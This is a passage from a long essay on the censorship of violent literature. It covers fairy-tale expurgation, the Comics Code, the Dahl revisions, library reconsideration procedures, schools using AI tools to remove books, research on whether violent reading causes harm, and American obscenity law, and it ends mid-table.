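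Later research seriously undermined Wertham's evidence. Carol Tilley, a scholar of libraries and children's reading, went to his papers to look for letters from librarians. Tilley (2013) recalls noticing inconsistencies by the end of the first day. Some of the evidence matched Wertham's book, but much did not. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that he had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other possible causes of their behaviour. Tilley wrote in a 2012 article, quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric*, that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

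This means the case histories can't support the conclusions Wertham drew from them, but it doesn't prove that violent comics are harmless. The discovery came 58 years after the Code, partly because researchers couldn't access his papers until 2010.

According to CBLDF's *Researcher Proves Wertham Fabricated Evidence Against Comics* (2013), the rules all but destroyed horror, crime and adventure comics. CBLDF campaigns against the censorship of comics, and television was also drawing young readers away at the time, so the Code may not have been the only cause. But publishers did close successful horror titles such as *Tales from the Crypt*. The association relaxed the rules in 1971 to allow vampires and werewolves in the tradition of classic literature, and the last major publishers abandoned the Code in 2011. Publishers have since reprinted the old horror comics, but reprints can't replace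 any comics that were never made because of the Code.

### Two versions of Roald Dahl

In February 2023 the *Daily Telegraph* reported that Puffin, Penguin's children's imprint, had made hundreds of changes to new editions of Roald Dahl's books. Augustus Gloop in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* was now "enormous" rather than "enormously fat". Matilda, who had travelled in her imagination to India with Rudyard Kipling, now went to California with John Steinbeck. Puffin also added a sentence to a passage in *The Witches* about bald women who wear wigs, stating that there is nothing wrong with wearing one.

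Most of the changes concerned weight, looks, gender, race and mental health. The giants in *The BFG* still eat children. Editors objected to different things than they had in Bowdler's day, but violence was again not their main concern.

The Roald Dahl Story Company, which manages the rights, said that publishers often review the language when they reprint old books, and that it wanted all children to be able to enjoy the stories. It described the changes as small and carefully considered. The novelist Salman Rushdie called them "absurd censorship". Dahl himself had rewritten the Oompa-Loompas, who were African pygmies in the first edition of *Charlie*, for a 1973 edition after critics called the portrayal racist. But he died in 1990 and could not approve the later changes.

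The publisher stated on the copyright page of the new books that it regularly reviewed the language. It did not identify the new wording, so a parent would have had to compare two copies line by line to find the differences. Some e-book owners found that the new text had replaced the one they had bought.

About a week after the *Telegraph* report, Penguin announced that it would also publish 17 of the books with their original text, as *The Roald Dahl Classic Collection*. This answered the complaint that the original wording would disappear from shops, though buyers still have to know that there are two versions and which is which.

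### Which changes readers can find and undo

The amount of text that an editor cuts matters less than whether readers know about it and can still get the original.

| | What readers could know | Access to the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| **The Grimms' later editions** | The 1819 preface announced cuts but did not mark them | Readers needed an old copy; a complete English translation came only in 2014 |
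| **Taylor's translation** | The notes recorded some changes | Only for people who could read German |
| ***The Family Shakspeare*** | The title page announced omissions | Complete editions stayed on sale |
| **Comics Code** | A seal showed approval, not what the reviewers had stopped | None, if nobody had made the comic |
| **Dahl, 2023** | A general notice gave no list of changes | Penguin sold both versions after the protests |

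If a parent asks a chatbot for "Cinderella" as a bedtime story, the chatbot can reasonably leave out the blinding, especially if it mentions the cut and offers the Grimms' ending. But a historian who asks it to translate the 1812 "Rapunzel" needs the line about the tight clothes. If the model substitutes the 1857 version of that line without saying so, the historian gets the wrong evidence about what the Grimms first published.

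Language models already replace wording without notice. GPT-4o-mini toned down slurs, and a language model may rewrite old texts for Common Corpus. Keeping the originals and labelling the rewritten copies would avoid much of the damage, as it did with Dahl's books.

A model that refuses to write any new horror story works more like the Comics Code. The loss is hard to measure because no uncut version of the missing story exists. A writer can sometimes switch to another tool, much as some comics artists found publishers outside the Code, but that helps little if all the major tools follow the same rule.

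Expurgation was also fairly easy to detect in print. Ashliman could compare two editions of "Rapunzel", and the *Telegraph* could do the same with Dahl's books. A chatbot's translation may exist only in one person's conversation, and someone who can't read the source language will not notice a missing sentence without a note marking the omission.

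## How do librarians decide, and what happens when schools ask an AI instead?

Librarians judge whether a whole book suits the readers they serve, and when somebody objects, they follow a slow written procedure. The schools that have turned to AI have mostly asked it only whether a book contains a certain kind of material, which plenty of good literature does.

Unlike the editors who expurgated fairy tales, librarians leave the text alone and choose which books to buy and where to shelve them. A school could offer its youngest pupils a picture-book "Cinderella" and keep the complete Grimms, with the blinded stepsisters, for its oldest.

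### Choosing books for an age group

A well-run school library follows a selection policy that the school's board has approved. The usual criteria include literary quality, accuracy, relevance to the curriculum, and suitability for the pupils' interests, age and emotional development. Violent books can meet these criteria. A library may stock a graphic novel about the trenches because it supports a course on the First World War, and reject a less violent thriller because it is dull.

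Librarians can't read every book before buying it, so they rely on professional reviews in magazines such as *School Library Journal* and *Booklist*, which often suggest an age range. A school that consults a chatbot likewise relies on a secondhand account, but the chatbot, unlike a professional reviewer, may not have read the book.

Reading ability is a poor guide to maturity. A graphic novel of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has far fewer words than the original, so an 11-year-old who reads poorly could finish it, but the pictures may make the torture harder to take. A librarian who knows the pupils can suggest it to one and recommend a different book to another.

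Shelving books by age helps readers find suitable ones, and it restricts nobody if a 12-year-old may still borrow from the teenage shelves. It becomes a restriction when staff use it to keep readers away from books. The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) lists several ways to restrict a book without removing it: moving it to a section for readers older than its intended audience, giving it a prejudicial label, taking it out of the online catalogue or off the open shelves, or requiring a parent's permission.

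### What the professional bodies say about children

Under the American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights, a library should not deny anyone access because of their age. The association's guidance on minors is that parents may decide what their own children read, but not what other people's children read. It also opposes using private rating systems, such as film ratings, to decide what a child may borrow, for much the same reason it opposes prejudicial labels.

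These positions concern access to books a library already has. They don't require a primary school to buy *A Clockwork Orange*, because a librarian choosing books for six-year-olds can leave it out under the selection policy.

In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Library and Information Professionals (CILIP) commits its members to intellectual freedom, including freedom from censorship. It has long advised libraries not to exclude lawful published material on moral, political or religious grounds to satisfy a pressure group. CILIP's chief executive, Louis Coiffait-Gunn, argues in Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) that children are entitled to any lawful information appropriate for their age. That leaves open who decides what is appropriate, and British schools have no statutory guidance on the question because the law doesn't require them to have a library.

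### How reconsideration works

When somebody formally challenges a book, the library reviews its decision to offer it. Policies vary, but the procedure that American librarians recommend runs roughly as follows:

1. **Written complaint.** If a conversation with the librarian doesn't settle the matter, the person fills in a form that identifies the book and explains the objection.
2. **Continued access.** The book stays on the shelf during the review, so a complaint alone can't remove it.
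3. **Reading.** A committee, usually of librarians, teachers and administrators, reads the whole book and looks up its reviews.
4. **Judgement.** The committee asks whether the book meets the selection policy, which is different from asking whether its members like it.
5. **Written decision.** The committee recommends keeping, moving or removing the book and gives its reasons.
6. **Appeal.** Anyone dissatisfied with the result can take it to the school or library board.
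7. **A limit on repeats.** The decision stands for a set number of years, so opponents can't wear the library down by filing the same complaint every term.

Reading the whole book is the step that takes the most work, and it matters most when the complaint is about violence. A complaint typically quotes the worst page, much as a filter may see only one fragment, so the committee has to find out how the rest of the book treats that violence.

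The procedure suits one complaint about one book. The typical challenge used to come from a parent objecting to something their own child was reading. In 2025 individual parents brought less than 3% of American challenges, according to the American Library Association, while pressure groups, officials and other decision makers brought 92%. Of the titles challenged, 94% were on lists of several titles, and the challengers often hadn't read them. The association counted 487 attempts against books, which targeted 8,596 titles (with repeats), or nearly 18 per attempt.

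Texas shows how large such lists can get. Its lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, threatened to reduce funding for any school district whose libraries held any of 2,266 listed books, according to Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*. Suppose that a district owned all of them and that a book takes six hours to read. Each committee member would need:

2,266 × 6 = 13,596 hours

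That is nearly seven years of full-time work. An administrator with a deadline will look for a shortcut, and many schools took one even before chatbots were common. According to School Library Journal's *PEN America Releases Latest Public Schools Book Ban Report*, only 4% of the books that PEN America, a free expression group, counted as banned in 2021–22 had gone through the recommended process.

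### How many books schools and libraries remove

The American Library Association recorded challenges to 4,235 different titles in 2025, five short of its record, compared with an average of 273 a year from 2001 to 2020. Libraries removed 5,668 books, more than in any other year since 1990, and restricted access to another 920. But the number of separate attempts to censor library materials and services fell from 821 in 2024 to 713 in 2025, according to American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026), so each attempt now tends to target many books.

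PEN America's total for the 2025–26 school year is about twice as high, at 11,982 bans affecting 7,370 titles (Italie, 2026, *PEN America*, Associated Press). The previous year's total was 6,870. The 2025–26 bans took place in only 114 school districts (Hershberger, 2026, *School Book Bans Hit Record High Last Year*). Texas alone had 8,193 of them, or 68% (Ardary, 2026, *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says*). Florida had over 3,200, so the two states account for about 95%.

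The two organisations count different things:

| | American Library Association | PEN America |
|---|---|---|
| **Latest period** | Calendar year 2025 | School year 2025–26 |
| **Places** | Public, school and academic libraries | Public schools |
| **Removals** | 5,668 | 11,982 |
| **Book taken away during a review** | Not a ban | A ban |
| **Book kept but restricted** | A separate count | A ban |
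| **Main sources** | Library workers' reports and the news | Includes thousands of cases from public records requests |

In 2023–24, 44% of the bans in PEN America's *Banned in the USA* were temporary removals of books "pending investigation". Whether these should count as bans is debatable, but pupils can't borrow a book that is in a storeroom, and a school that followed the recommended procedure would have left it on the shelf. Both counts probably miss many cases, since a librarian who quietly removes a book may never tell anyone.

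Neither organisation gives a figure for how often challengers cite violence. The reasons the American Library Association heard most often in 2025 were alleged obscenity for minors, LGBTQ+ representation, race and social justice, and political or religious views, not violence. Italie similarly reports race, racism, sexuality and gender identity as the most common themes behind challenges.

PEN America analysed the 3,743 titles that schools banned in 2024–25 and found nonsexual violence in 57% of them, more than any other theme. Its report *Facts & Fiction* lists consensual sex fifth at 34%, with only 10% of the titles describing it "on the page". K-12 Dive reports that the violence category includes war, slavery, genocide and even natural disasters, so it would cover much of any history collection. These percentages describe what is in the books, not why schools removed them. We can't tell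 whether violence made removal more likely without knowing how common it is in the books that schools kept.

Schools do remove violent books under rules about other subjects. Stephen King, best known for horror, was the most banned author in 2025–26, with 312 removals. PEN America reports that the titles banned the year before included *Night*, Elie Wiesel's memoir of Auschwitz and Buchenwald. Sexual violence appeared in 19% of the titles banned that year, and a rule against describing sex can lead schools to remove a survivor's account of rape along with an erotic novel.

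### Mason City: one question about 50 books

In 2023, Mason City, Iowa, became the first American school district known to have used AI to decide which books to remove. A new state law required school library books to be "age-appropriate" and excluded anything with a description or visual depiction of a sex act. The governor signed it on 26 May, and it took effect on 1 July. Penalties didn't start until January, but the district wanted to comply before the school year began.

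Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, explained the method in PopSci's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023). Administrators compiled a list of commonly challenged books, then dropped from the list those challenged for reasons other than sex. For each remaining title in the district's libraries, they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?" If ChatGPT answered yes, staff put the book into storage.

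*An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that ChatGPT answered yes for 19 of almost 50 books. Several of the 19 are largely about violence. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about a woman who killed her child to save her from slavery, Jodi Picoult's *Nineteen Minutes* is about a school shooting, and Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin* is about a teacher who dies after his students kidnap him.

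Exman said the staff had more important things to do than work out "how to protect kids from books". She wanted a "defensible process" that showed good faith with little time and effort, and didn't present this one as a good way to judge literature. She had read and taught many commonly challenged books and checked some answers against her own knowledge. Nothing on the final list surprised the district's teacher librarian. The superintendent, Pat Hamilton, also compared the list with BookLooks, a website where parents rate books.

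The method arguably kept books on the shelf. Books challenged only for violence never went to ChatGPT, and about 30 of the 50 titles that did go to it stayed, whereas a nervous administrator could have removed them all. Hamilton also argued that the normal procedure wouldn't have helped, because the district would have risked breaking the law even if a committee had voted to keep the 19 books. If so, the law caused most of the overblocking, and even a perfectly accurate chatbot would have removed *Beloved*.

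But the answers weren't reliable either. When PopSci asked ChatGPT whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", it listed only four as having them and nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since a brief, restrained description of sex could count as a sex act without being explicit. ChatGPT's answers about *The Kite Runner* were also inconsistent. One listed the novel as having little or no explicit sexual content, and another described a sexual assault in it.

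EPIC's *AI Harm Report* (2023) describes a smaller test, in which the digital privacy group asked ChatGPT about ten commonly assigned books. ChatGPT invented an author for one of them and answered that *To Kill a Mockingbird* did not include a sex act. EPIC treats the second answer as an error because the plot centers on a sexual assault case. That's arguable, because the rape in the novel is a false accusation, and a person who has read the book needs to judge whether courtroom testimony about it amounts to a description of a sex act. The invented author is the clearer error, but ten books are too few to estimate an error rate.

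The programmer Willison, in *An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT*, identified a more basic problem. OpenAI doesn't disclose which books its models have learnt from, so nobody outside the company could know whether ChatGPT had seen the full text of the books on the list. It might have been repeating what reviewers and campaigners had written about them. People had often accused these books of being too sexual, so the internet would have contained many such accusations.

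Mason City's school district had a reconsideration policy. After a written objection, the superintendent would convene a committee within two weeks, and the committee would make a recommendation within five school days of meeting. The district had never used the policy because it had never received a complaint. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association thought the district should have followed the policy anyway, even if doing so took longer.

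### Salford: AI reasons for 193 titles

In November 2025 the head of a secondary school in Greater Manchester noticed Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a book about violent misogyny online, in the librarian's slides of recommended reading. Index on Censorship, a British free expression group, first reported the story in March 2026 and called the librarian "Emily" to protect her identity. The Mill's *Revealed* then identified the school as the Lowry Academy in Salford, which teaches pupils aged 11 to 16.

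Emily had bought the book for the oldest pupils after safeguarding training about incels, an online subculture of resentful single men. When the head objected, she moved it to the staff library. The school then started an investigation. One morning she found gaps on the shelves and learnt that the library would close as a temporary safeguarding measure.

Emily says the school told her to remove books that were not written for children, had themes that could upset children, or could be inappropriate or a safeguarding risk. Nobody defined "inappropriate". Less than a week after Remembrance Day, she took out biographies of Second World War airmen because they were books for adults. The same rule would remove *Macbeth* and *Frankenstein*, which many English schools teach for exams.

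The school's "final List of alleged books with inappropriate content" has 193 entries, about a third of them volumes of manga (Japanese comics). Others include Michelle Obama's autobiography, a cricketer's memoir and a book called *Can We Ever Kill?* Some entries are easier to defend, such as the *Game of Thrones* novels. George R. R. Martin wrote them for adults, and careful librarians might disagree about whether to stock them for 11-year-olds.

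A spreadsheet listed a reason for each title. Elliott reports in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves* that the graphic novel of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was listed for "themes of torture, violence, sexual coercion", and *Twilight* for romance, sexual tension and "violence involving vampires and werewolves". In one document, the school admitted that AI had generated these categorisations but said it considered them "broadly accurate".

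That is true of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The hero is tortured, and Orwell wanted readers to be horrified by it. The mistake was to treat an accurate description as a reason to remove the book. The entry for Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Soul Music* is worse. Its warning that the book "may include" sexual material, violence, abuse, substance misuse or distressing themes could apply to almost any novel for adults. CILIP's School Libraries Group, which commented on the list for Emily, said that none of it was true of *Soul Music*.

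It isn't known whether AI also chose the titles. The Mill calls the three criteria for removal AI-generated, but Index on Censorship attributes only the categorisations to AI. If people chose the books and then used a chatbot to supply the reasons, the AI made a hasty decision look like a considered review of 193 entries.

The school disputes Emily's account. It told The Mill that it had not banned any books, and that after an audit it had put them into age-appropriate categories and returned all but "a very small number" to the shelves. That may be where most of the books ended up, but Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026) quotes a school email listing books that the safeguarding lead "has removed from the library". A school report also acknowledged that several removals seemed to be based on assumptions about a book's themes or its classification as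 an adult text.

Emily resigned under stress. In January 2026 the local authority upheld a safeguarding complaint against her for introducing inappropriate material, but found she had caused no direct harm. Caroline Roche, who chairs the School Libraries Group, says the decision will prevent Emily from ever working in a school again. Roche thinks the school should have had a library policy and discussed specific books with Emily.

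Emily had been managing access by age. She kept a section for pupils about to leave school, and put *The Crow*, a graphic novel whose plot starts with a rape and murder, near her desk and away from younger readers. Pupils who borrowed it got a warning about its contents. The American Library Association might object to some of this, but her approach let 15-year-olds read the book after talking to somebody who knew it.

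The Salford school doesn't appear to have had a reconsideration policy, so the table compares both cases with the recommended procedure.

| Step | Mason City | Salford |
|---|---|---|
| **Written complaint** | None; the district was responding to a law | None reported; the head objected to one book and the audit spread to others |
| **Continued access** | Staff put the 19 books in storage | Staff removed books and closed the library |
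| **Committee reads the whole book** | No committee; Exman had read some of the books | No committee reported |
| **Judgement under the selection policy** | No; one question about sex | No; three broad criteria for removal |
| **Written reasons** | ChatGPT's answer to that question | A short AI-written note for each title |
| **Appeal about the books** | None reported | None reported |
| **Limit on repeats** | Did not arise | The school removed two titles it had defended against a parent two years earlier |

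Those two titles were *Heartstopper* and *The Black Flamingo*. The school has since reinstated *The Black Flamingo*.

### Software that scans whole books

One weakness of Mason City's method was that ChatGPT might never have had access to the books' text. Newer tools avoid this problem by scanning the full text. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’*, published in April 2026, describes several of them, some made for campaigners and others for schools.

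BLOCKADE is a program that sends a book's text to a model from OpenAI or xAI and produces a report that a campaigner can attach to a challenge. It combines two methods used in ordinary filters, a word list and a written instruction to the model. The list has roughly 300 words, each with a severity score. The instruction defines inappropriate material as "content offensive to conservative values" and leaves the model to work out what those values are. The program also tells the model not to explain its decisions, so a committee that received the report would have a score but no reasoning to check. Jeremy Blackburn, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told 404 Media that an explanation would be very useful for this kind of task.

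NarraTrue, which went on sale this spring, charges $5 to scan a book for sensitive material and returns a file of verbatim excerpts with page numbers. This could save a committee time if its members then read the pages around each excerpt. But the file contains only the passages most likely to cause offence, and someone who read only those passages from *Night* would learn little about why Wiesel wrote it.

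Schools are also buying software that scans books. The school district in New Braunfels, Texas, signed a contract worth nearly $9,000 with BookmarkED, which had promised a "truly defensible process" in its emails, almost the phrase Exman had used in Iowa. In November 2025, an elementary school librarian in the district wrote to colleagues that staff had agreed to look for material that ran throughout a book "taken as a whole". The librarian wasn't certain, but thought the software flagged a book "if it has any content at all".

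The librarian also felt that BookmarkED flagged more each time somebody ran it. Repeated scans can cause this even if the software never changes. Suppose that each scan has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless book, that the errors are independent, and that staff keep every flag. The chance of at least one flag in four scans is then:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

New Braunfels has removed more than 1,400 books to comply with state law, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project, which opposes the removals. 404 Media doesn't establish how many of those the software flagged, and the district says it is still exploring the product. Courier Texas reports that the books removed there include Tennessee Williams's *A Streetcar Named Desire*. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is gone from schools in Brazosport, another Texas district. PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans* links AI more directly to a third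 Texas case, in which a district used it to review materials and pulled *To Kill a Mockingbird* and 39 other titles.

These tools can also repeat other districts' removals, including mistaken ones. BookmarkED shows a school what activists are saying about a book and whether other districts have kept or removed it. In several cases, AI recommended banning books because other places had banned them, creating a "snowball effect", according to PEN America's October 2026 report, which Common Dreams quotes.

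Utah's law makes this more serious, because a book disappears from every public school in the state once three districts, or two districts and five charter schools, have removed it for sexual content. The rule seems to assume that several committees are less likely to be wrong than one. If three committees each had a 10% chance of wrongly removing a book, and judged it independently, the chance that all three would do so is:

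0.1^3 = 0.1%

If all three simply followed the same misleading report, the chance would be 10%, a hundred times as high.

Some Utah committees have relied on reports from Rated Books, a website whose volunteers use Gemini and ChatGPT to help decide whether passages break state law. Its founder, Brooke Stephens, has written that AI tends to flag things that Stephens would not consider illegal. Jessica Horton, who monitors book challenges in a Utah district that still had an appeal stage, has won several appeals against removals in which the committee had relied on reports that took a book out of context.

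Most of these tools and laws target sexual content, so they provide little direct evidence about violence. The Salford list is the clearest case in which an AI gave violence as a reason for removing literature. But a tool that flags a book for any sexual content would presumably flag one for any violence if a state or school asked it to.

### Could AI help a library keep books?

Stroshane, who writes for the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, reversed the question by asking ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books from Patrick's Texas list. He describes the list as primarily AI-generated. ChatGPT wrote favourable accounts of even the books Patrick had objected to most. Stroshane considers his prompt more objective because it follows a legal standard.

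The test shows that the wording of a question affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the books are good. Asking for a book's merits presumes that it has some, and ChatGPT could probably find educational merits in a bad novel too. It would be fairer to give ChatGPT the full text and ask for the best case on each side, with page numbers a librarian could check.

Stroshane's practical advice is stronger. He doesn't recommend using AI to review challenged books, but suggests that schools that do so use it only to clear them. If the AI identifies educational value in response to a carefully worded prompt, the book can stay without further work. Otherwise, a committee with the full text has to decide. A mistake by the AI could then leave an unsuitable book on the shelf or waste the committee's time, but it couldn't remove a good book by itself.

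This would also save a lot of reading. 404 Media's *AI Is Supercharging the War on Libraries, Education, and Human Knowledge* reports that the maker of Class-Shelf Plus, another scanner, claims it may cut manual review by more than 80%. If an AI could safely clear 80% of Patrick's 2,266 books, the committee would have about 453 left. At six hours each, each member would still need some 2,700 hours to read them, well over a year of full-time work. Even a good AI reviewer would not make the list manageable for a committee that intends to read the books.

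## Does reading about violence do harm, and when may it be withheld?

No study seems to have shown that reading violent literature makes people violent. A few experiments suggest that it can briefly affect how readers treat a stranger, and frightening stories do upset some children. American courts have generally not let governments restrict violent works on such evidence. Britain's newer law on online content is stricter. Its wording covers at least one of the classics that an American judge cited to show that children have always read gory stories.

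### Experiments on reading

In 2007 the psychologist Brad Bushman and colleagues tested whether violent scripture makes readers more aggressive. The Association for Psychological Science's *When God Sanctions Killing, the People Listen* describes the experiment. Students read a passage adapted from the Bible about the torture and murder of a woman and her husband's revenge. The researchers told half the students that it came from the Book of Judges and the other half that it came from an ancient scroll. Half of each group also read a verse in which God commands Israel to take up arms. Each student then played a reaction game against a supposed partner, in which the winner could blast the loser with noise of up to 105 decibels, about as loud as a fire alarm.

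The study sampled 248 students at Brigham Young University in Utah and 242 at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, according to a blog post, *Study Finds that Scripture Inspires Aggression in Students* (2007). At Brigham Young, where 99% believed in God and the Bible, students chose louder noise if they thought the passage was biblical or if it included the extra verse. In Amsterdam, where half believed in God, the verse still increased aggression, especially among believers, according to the abstract of *When God Sanctions Killing*.

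All the students read about the murder, so the experiment can't show that reading about violence makes people aggressive. It suggests that the same violence affects readers differently if an authority approves of it. That gives some support to filtering praise or encouragement of violence rather than violence itself.

*Backbiting and bloodshed in books* (Coyne, Ridge and colleagues, 2011) tested the effect of ordinary fiction on aggression. According to Pacific Standard's *Reading Fiction Impacts Aggressive Behavior*, 67 university students read a 1,200-word story about a quarrel between roommates. In one version, the roommates slap, scratch and throw things. In the other, one secretly films the other breaking dormitory rules and threatens to post the video online. While the students read, a supposed partner pestered them with messages such as "You're wasting my time!" Students who had read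 about the fight then gave this partner louder and longer blasts of noise than those who had read about the video. In a second experiment with 90 people, those who had read about the video threw the ball to their partner less often in a virtual game.

The two experiments suggest that readers who are already annoyed may copy the kind of aggression they have just read about. Nobody in either experiment read a peaceful story, so the results don't show whether reading about violence makes people more aggressive overall.

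*Is the Pen Mightier than the Sword?* (Pigden, 2021), a doctoral thesis from New Zealand, compared reading violence with watching it in three experiments, with mixed results. The first found no effects. In the second, both reading and watching violence made people less helpful than a control group, but reading violent fiction improved their scores on a test of understanding other people. In the third, reading violence increased aggression, though the effect depended on how aggressive and empathetic the readers already were. In Pigden's surveys, people who preferred reading fiction tended to be more empathetic and less aggressive.

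Surveys of teenagers point the other way. Stockdale and Coyne, in *Read anything mean lately?*, questioned 223 adolescents and found that those who read more about aggression also behaved more aggressively. This may be because aggressive teenagers prefer aggressive books. The researchers used a statistical model designed to allow for influence in both directions, but such models rest on assumptions that a survey can't check.

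These researchers also define aggression much more broadly than violence filters do. In *A Mean Read* (2011), Coyne, Callister and colleagues counted aggressive acts in 40 bestselling novels for adolescents. Insults, gossip and exclusion were more common than physical attacks, and most of the aggression had no consequences in the story. If reading about aggression does harm, a filter that removed every fight would still leave most of the harmful material in place.

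### What a blast of noise can show

The experiments assigned readers to stories at random, so they can show that the story caused a difference in behaviour. But the behaviour they measured differs from real violence, because a student who turns up the volume in a game has the researchers' permission, can't seriously hurt anyone and will never meet the victim. The test also takes place minutes after the reading, so it can't show whether an effect lasts until the next day, or what happens when a class spends a month discussing a war novel.

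Some measures are even further from violence. In *From page to person*, Enayati (2023) had high school students read about physical violence and then complete unfinished words, and found more aggressive completions. A reader who has just finished a battle scene may well think of "kill" before "kiln", which shows that the reader remembers the scene.

Small samples make matters worse. With 33 people in one group and 34 in the other, as in the first roommate experiment, researchers using the usual standard of significance have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least this large:

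2.8 × √(1/33 + 1/34) ≈ 0.68 standard deviations

Effects in media research are usually small. In 2018 Prescott, Sargent and Hull combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people. After adjusting for how aggressive the players already were and for other influences, they found a link of about 0.08 between violent games and later physical aggression, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. An experiment looking for an effect of that size would need about 600 people in each group. In a small experiment, only an unusually large difference will reach statistical significance, so small experiments that report an effect tend to exaggerate it.

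Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. *The Game Within the Game* describes two experiments on this problem, in which some participants were led to expect a link between violent games and aggression and others were led to expect none.

In a famous 1979 study, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences, many of them hostile, and found that these people then judged an ambiguous character as more hostile. McCarthy and Skowronski (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer*, reported 26 new attempts with 7,373 people in all, which found a difference of only about 0.08 points on a scale from 0 to 10. These studies tested judgement rather than behaviour, but the result should make us cautious about claims that a few violent words change how people act.

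The wider literature on violent media still leans towards a small effect. *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (2019) cites surveys, long-term studies and experiments that find an effect, but says that it is not large and that some studies can be expected to miss it. A more recent experiment, reported by Elggren, Ridge and Caruso (2025) in *An Investigation of the Effects of Violent Media on Spirituality and Hostility*, was inconclusive. Its 906 participants watched neutral, violent or prosocial videos, and the differences in hostility just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). If the videos had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least that large about 5% of the time. Watching a short video is also quite different from reading a novel such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*.

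### Fear

Fear is a more plausible harm for young children than aggression. In 1999 Harrison and Cantor asked about 150 American students whether something on a screen had frightened them badly in childhood or adolescence. About 90% could name an example. Many remembered trouble sleeping or eating, and around a quarter still felt some anxiety about what they had seen.

These are adults' memories of the most frightening thing each person could recall, nearly all from films and television, so we can't use them to estimate how often a book has the same effect. But they do show that a story can upset a child for a long time without making the child aggressive. A parent who asks for a gentler bedtime story usually wants to prevent that upset.

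Joanne Cantor's research found that preschool children react strongly to how something looks, while older children worry more about what could really happen. A friendly monster may therefore terrify a four-year-old but not a ten-year-old, who may instead lose sleep over a news report. Similarly, a picture of the witch in "Hansel and Gretel" could frighten a small child more than a sentence saying that she plans to eat Hansel. A severity scale that grades only physical injury would rank these cases in the wrong order for both age groups.

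### Bettelheim's defence of frightening tales

Bruno Bettelheim, an Austrian-born psychologist who ran a school for disturbed children in Chicago, thought frightening tales were good for children. His psychoanalytic argument in *The Uses of Enchantment* (1976) is that small children already feel rage, jealousy and the fear that their parents will abandon them, but can't put these feelings into words and may be ashamed of them. A fairy tale turns the feelings into a witch or a wolf, which the child can safely hate. The hero is usually small and weak but wins in the end, so the child learns that such dangers are survivable.

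In Bettelheim's view, a child who is furious with its mother can direct the anger at the wicked stepmother and keep its image of the good mother intact. He also thought the villain's punishment reassured the child by showing that justice had been done. He disliked softened versions because he believed that removing the witch left the child alone with the fear.

The editing history of the tales counts against this theory, since Wilhelm Grimm turned the cruel mothers into stepmothers only in later editions. The historian Robert Darnton criticised Bettelheim in 1984 for reading the tales as if they had no history. A child might still find the stepmother useful, but her presence in the tales can't be evidence that generations of storytellers discovered what children need.

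Bettelheim's evidence was also weak. He relied on his interpretation of the stories and his clinical experience, and didn't compare children who heard cruel versions with children who heard mild ones. In 1991 the folklorist Alan Dundes accused him of borrowing heavily from an earlier book by the psychiatrist Julius Heuscher without proper credit. After Bettelheim's death in 1990, some former residents of his school said that he had hit them, and his biographer Richard Pollak found that he had exaggerated his qualifications. None of this proves the theory wrong, but it gives readers less reason to trust his accounts of his patients.

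Hardly anyone has tested Bettelheim's theory directly since, though some related research is encouraging. In a 2021 study of 310 adults, Scrivner and colleagues found that fans of horror films reported less psychological distress early in the Covid-19 pandemic than other people did. Perhaps the films had given them practice at being afraid, but it is just as possible that calm people enjoy horror films. A proper test would randomly assign parents to read their children either the Grimms' "Hansel and Gretel" or a version without the oven for several weeks, and then compare the children's sleep and fears.

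### One passage and the weakest reader

Courts have had to rule on material that might harm someone without clear evidence of whether it does. The US First Amendment restrains governments rather than companies, so these rulings don't determine what a chatbot's maker may refuse. They are still useful because judges have had to settle whether to consider a passage or the whole book, and which reader to worry about.

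The strictest answer came from England in 1868, when the court in *Regina v. Hicklin* asked whether material tended "to deprave and corrupt" people who were open to such influences and might get hold of it. The case concerned an anti-Catholic pamphlet that quoted priests' manuals on hearing confessions. The man who sold it wanted to expose the Church, but the court held that his good intentions did not matter. Like the Indigenous artist whose post Facebook removed, he was quoting something to condemn it.

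American courts adopted the Hicklin rule and let prosecutors rely on isolated passages. A court could then condemn a book for one page that might corrupt one impressionable reader, much as an automated filter can block a book because of one fragment.

James Joyce's *Ulysses* helped end this approach. Customs officers seized a copy that the publisher Random House had arranged to import as a test case. In 1933 Judge John Woolsey read the whole novel, considered its effect on a person with average sexual instincts, and allowed it into the country. An appeals court agreed the next year. The Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin rule in 1957, in *Roth v. United States*, and told courts to consider the dominant theme of the whole work and its effect on the average person.

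In another case that year, *Butler v. Michigan*, the Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it a crime to sell anyone a book that might corrupt the young. Alfred Butler, a bookseller, had sold one to a police officer. The Court held that the law left adults with only what was fit for children, and Justice Felix Frankfurter compared it to burning the house "to roast the pig". Eleven years later, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a narrower law, which forbade the sale of certain sexual material to minors but left adults free to buy it.

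### Why the obscenity test leaves out violence

The current American test for obscenity comes from *Miller v. California* (1973). In 2005, California copied much of it into a law against selling or renting "violent video games" to anyone under 18.

| | *Miller*: obscenity | California: violent games |
|---|---|---|
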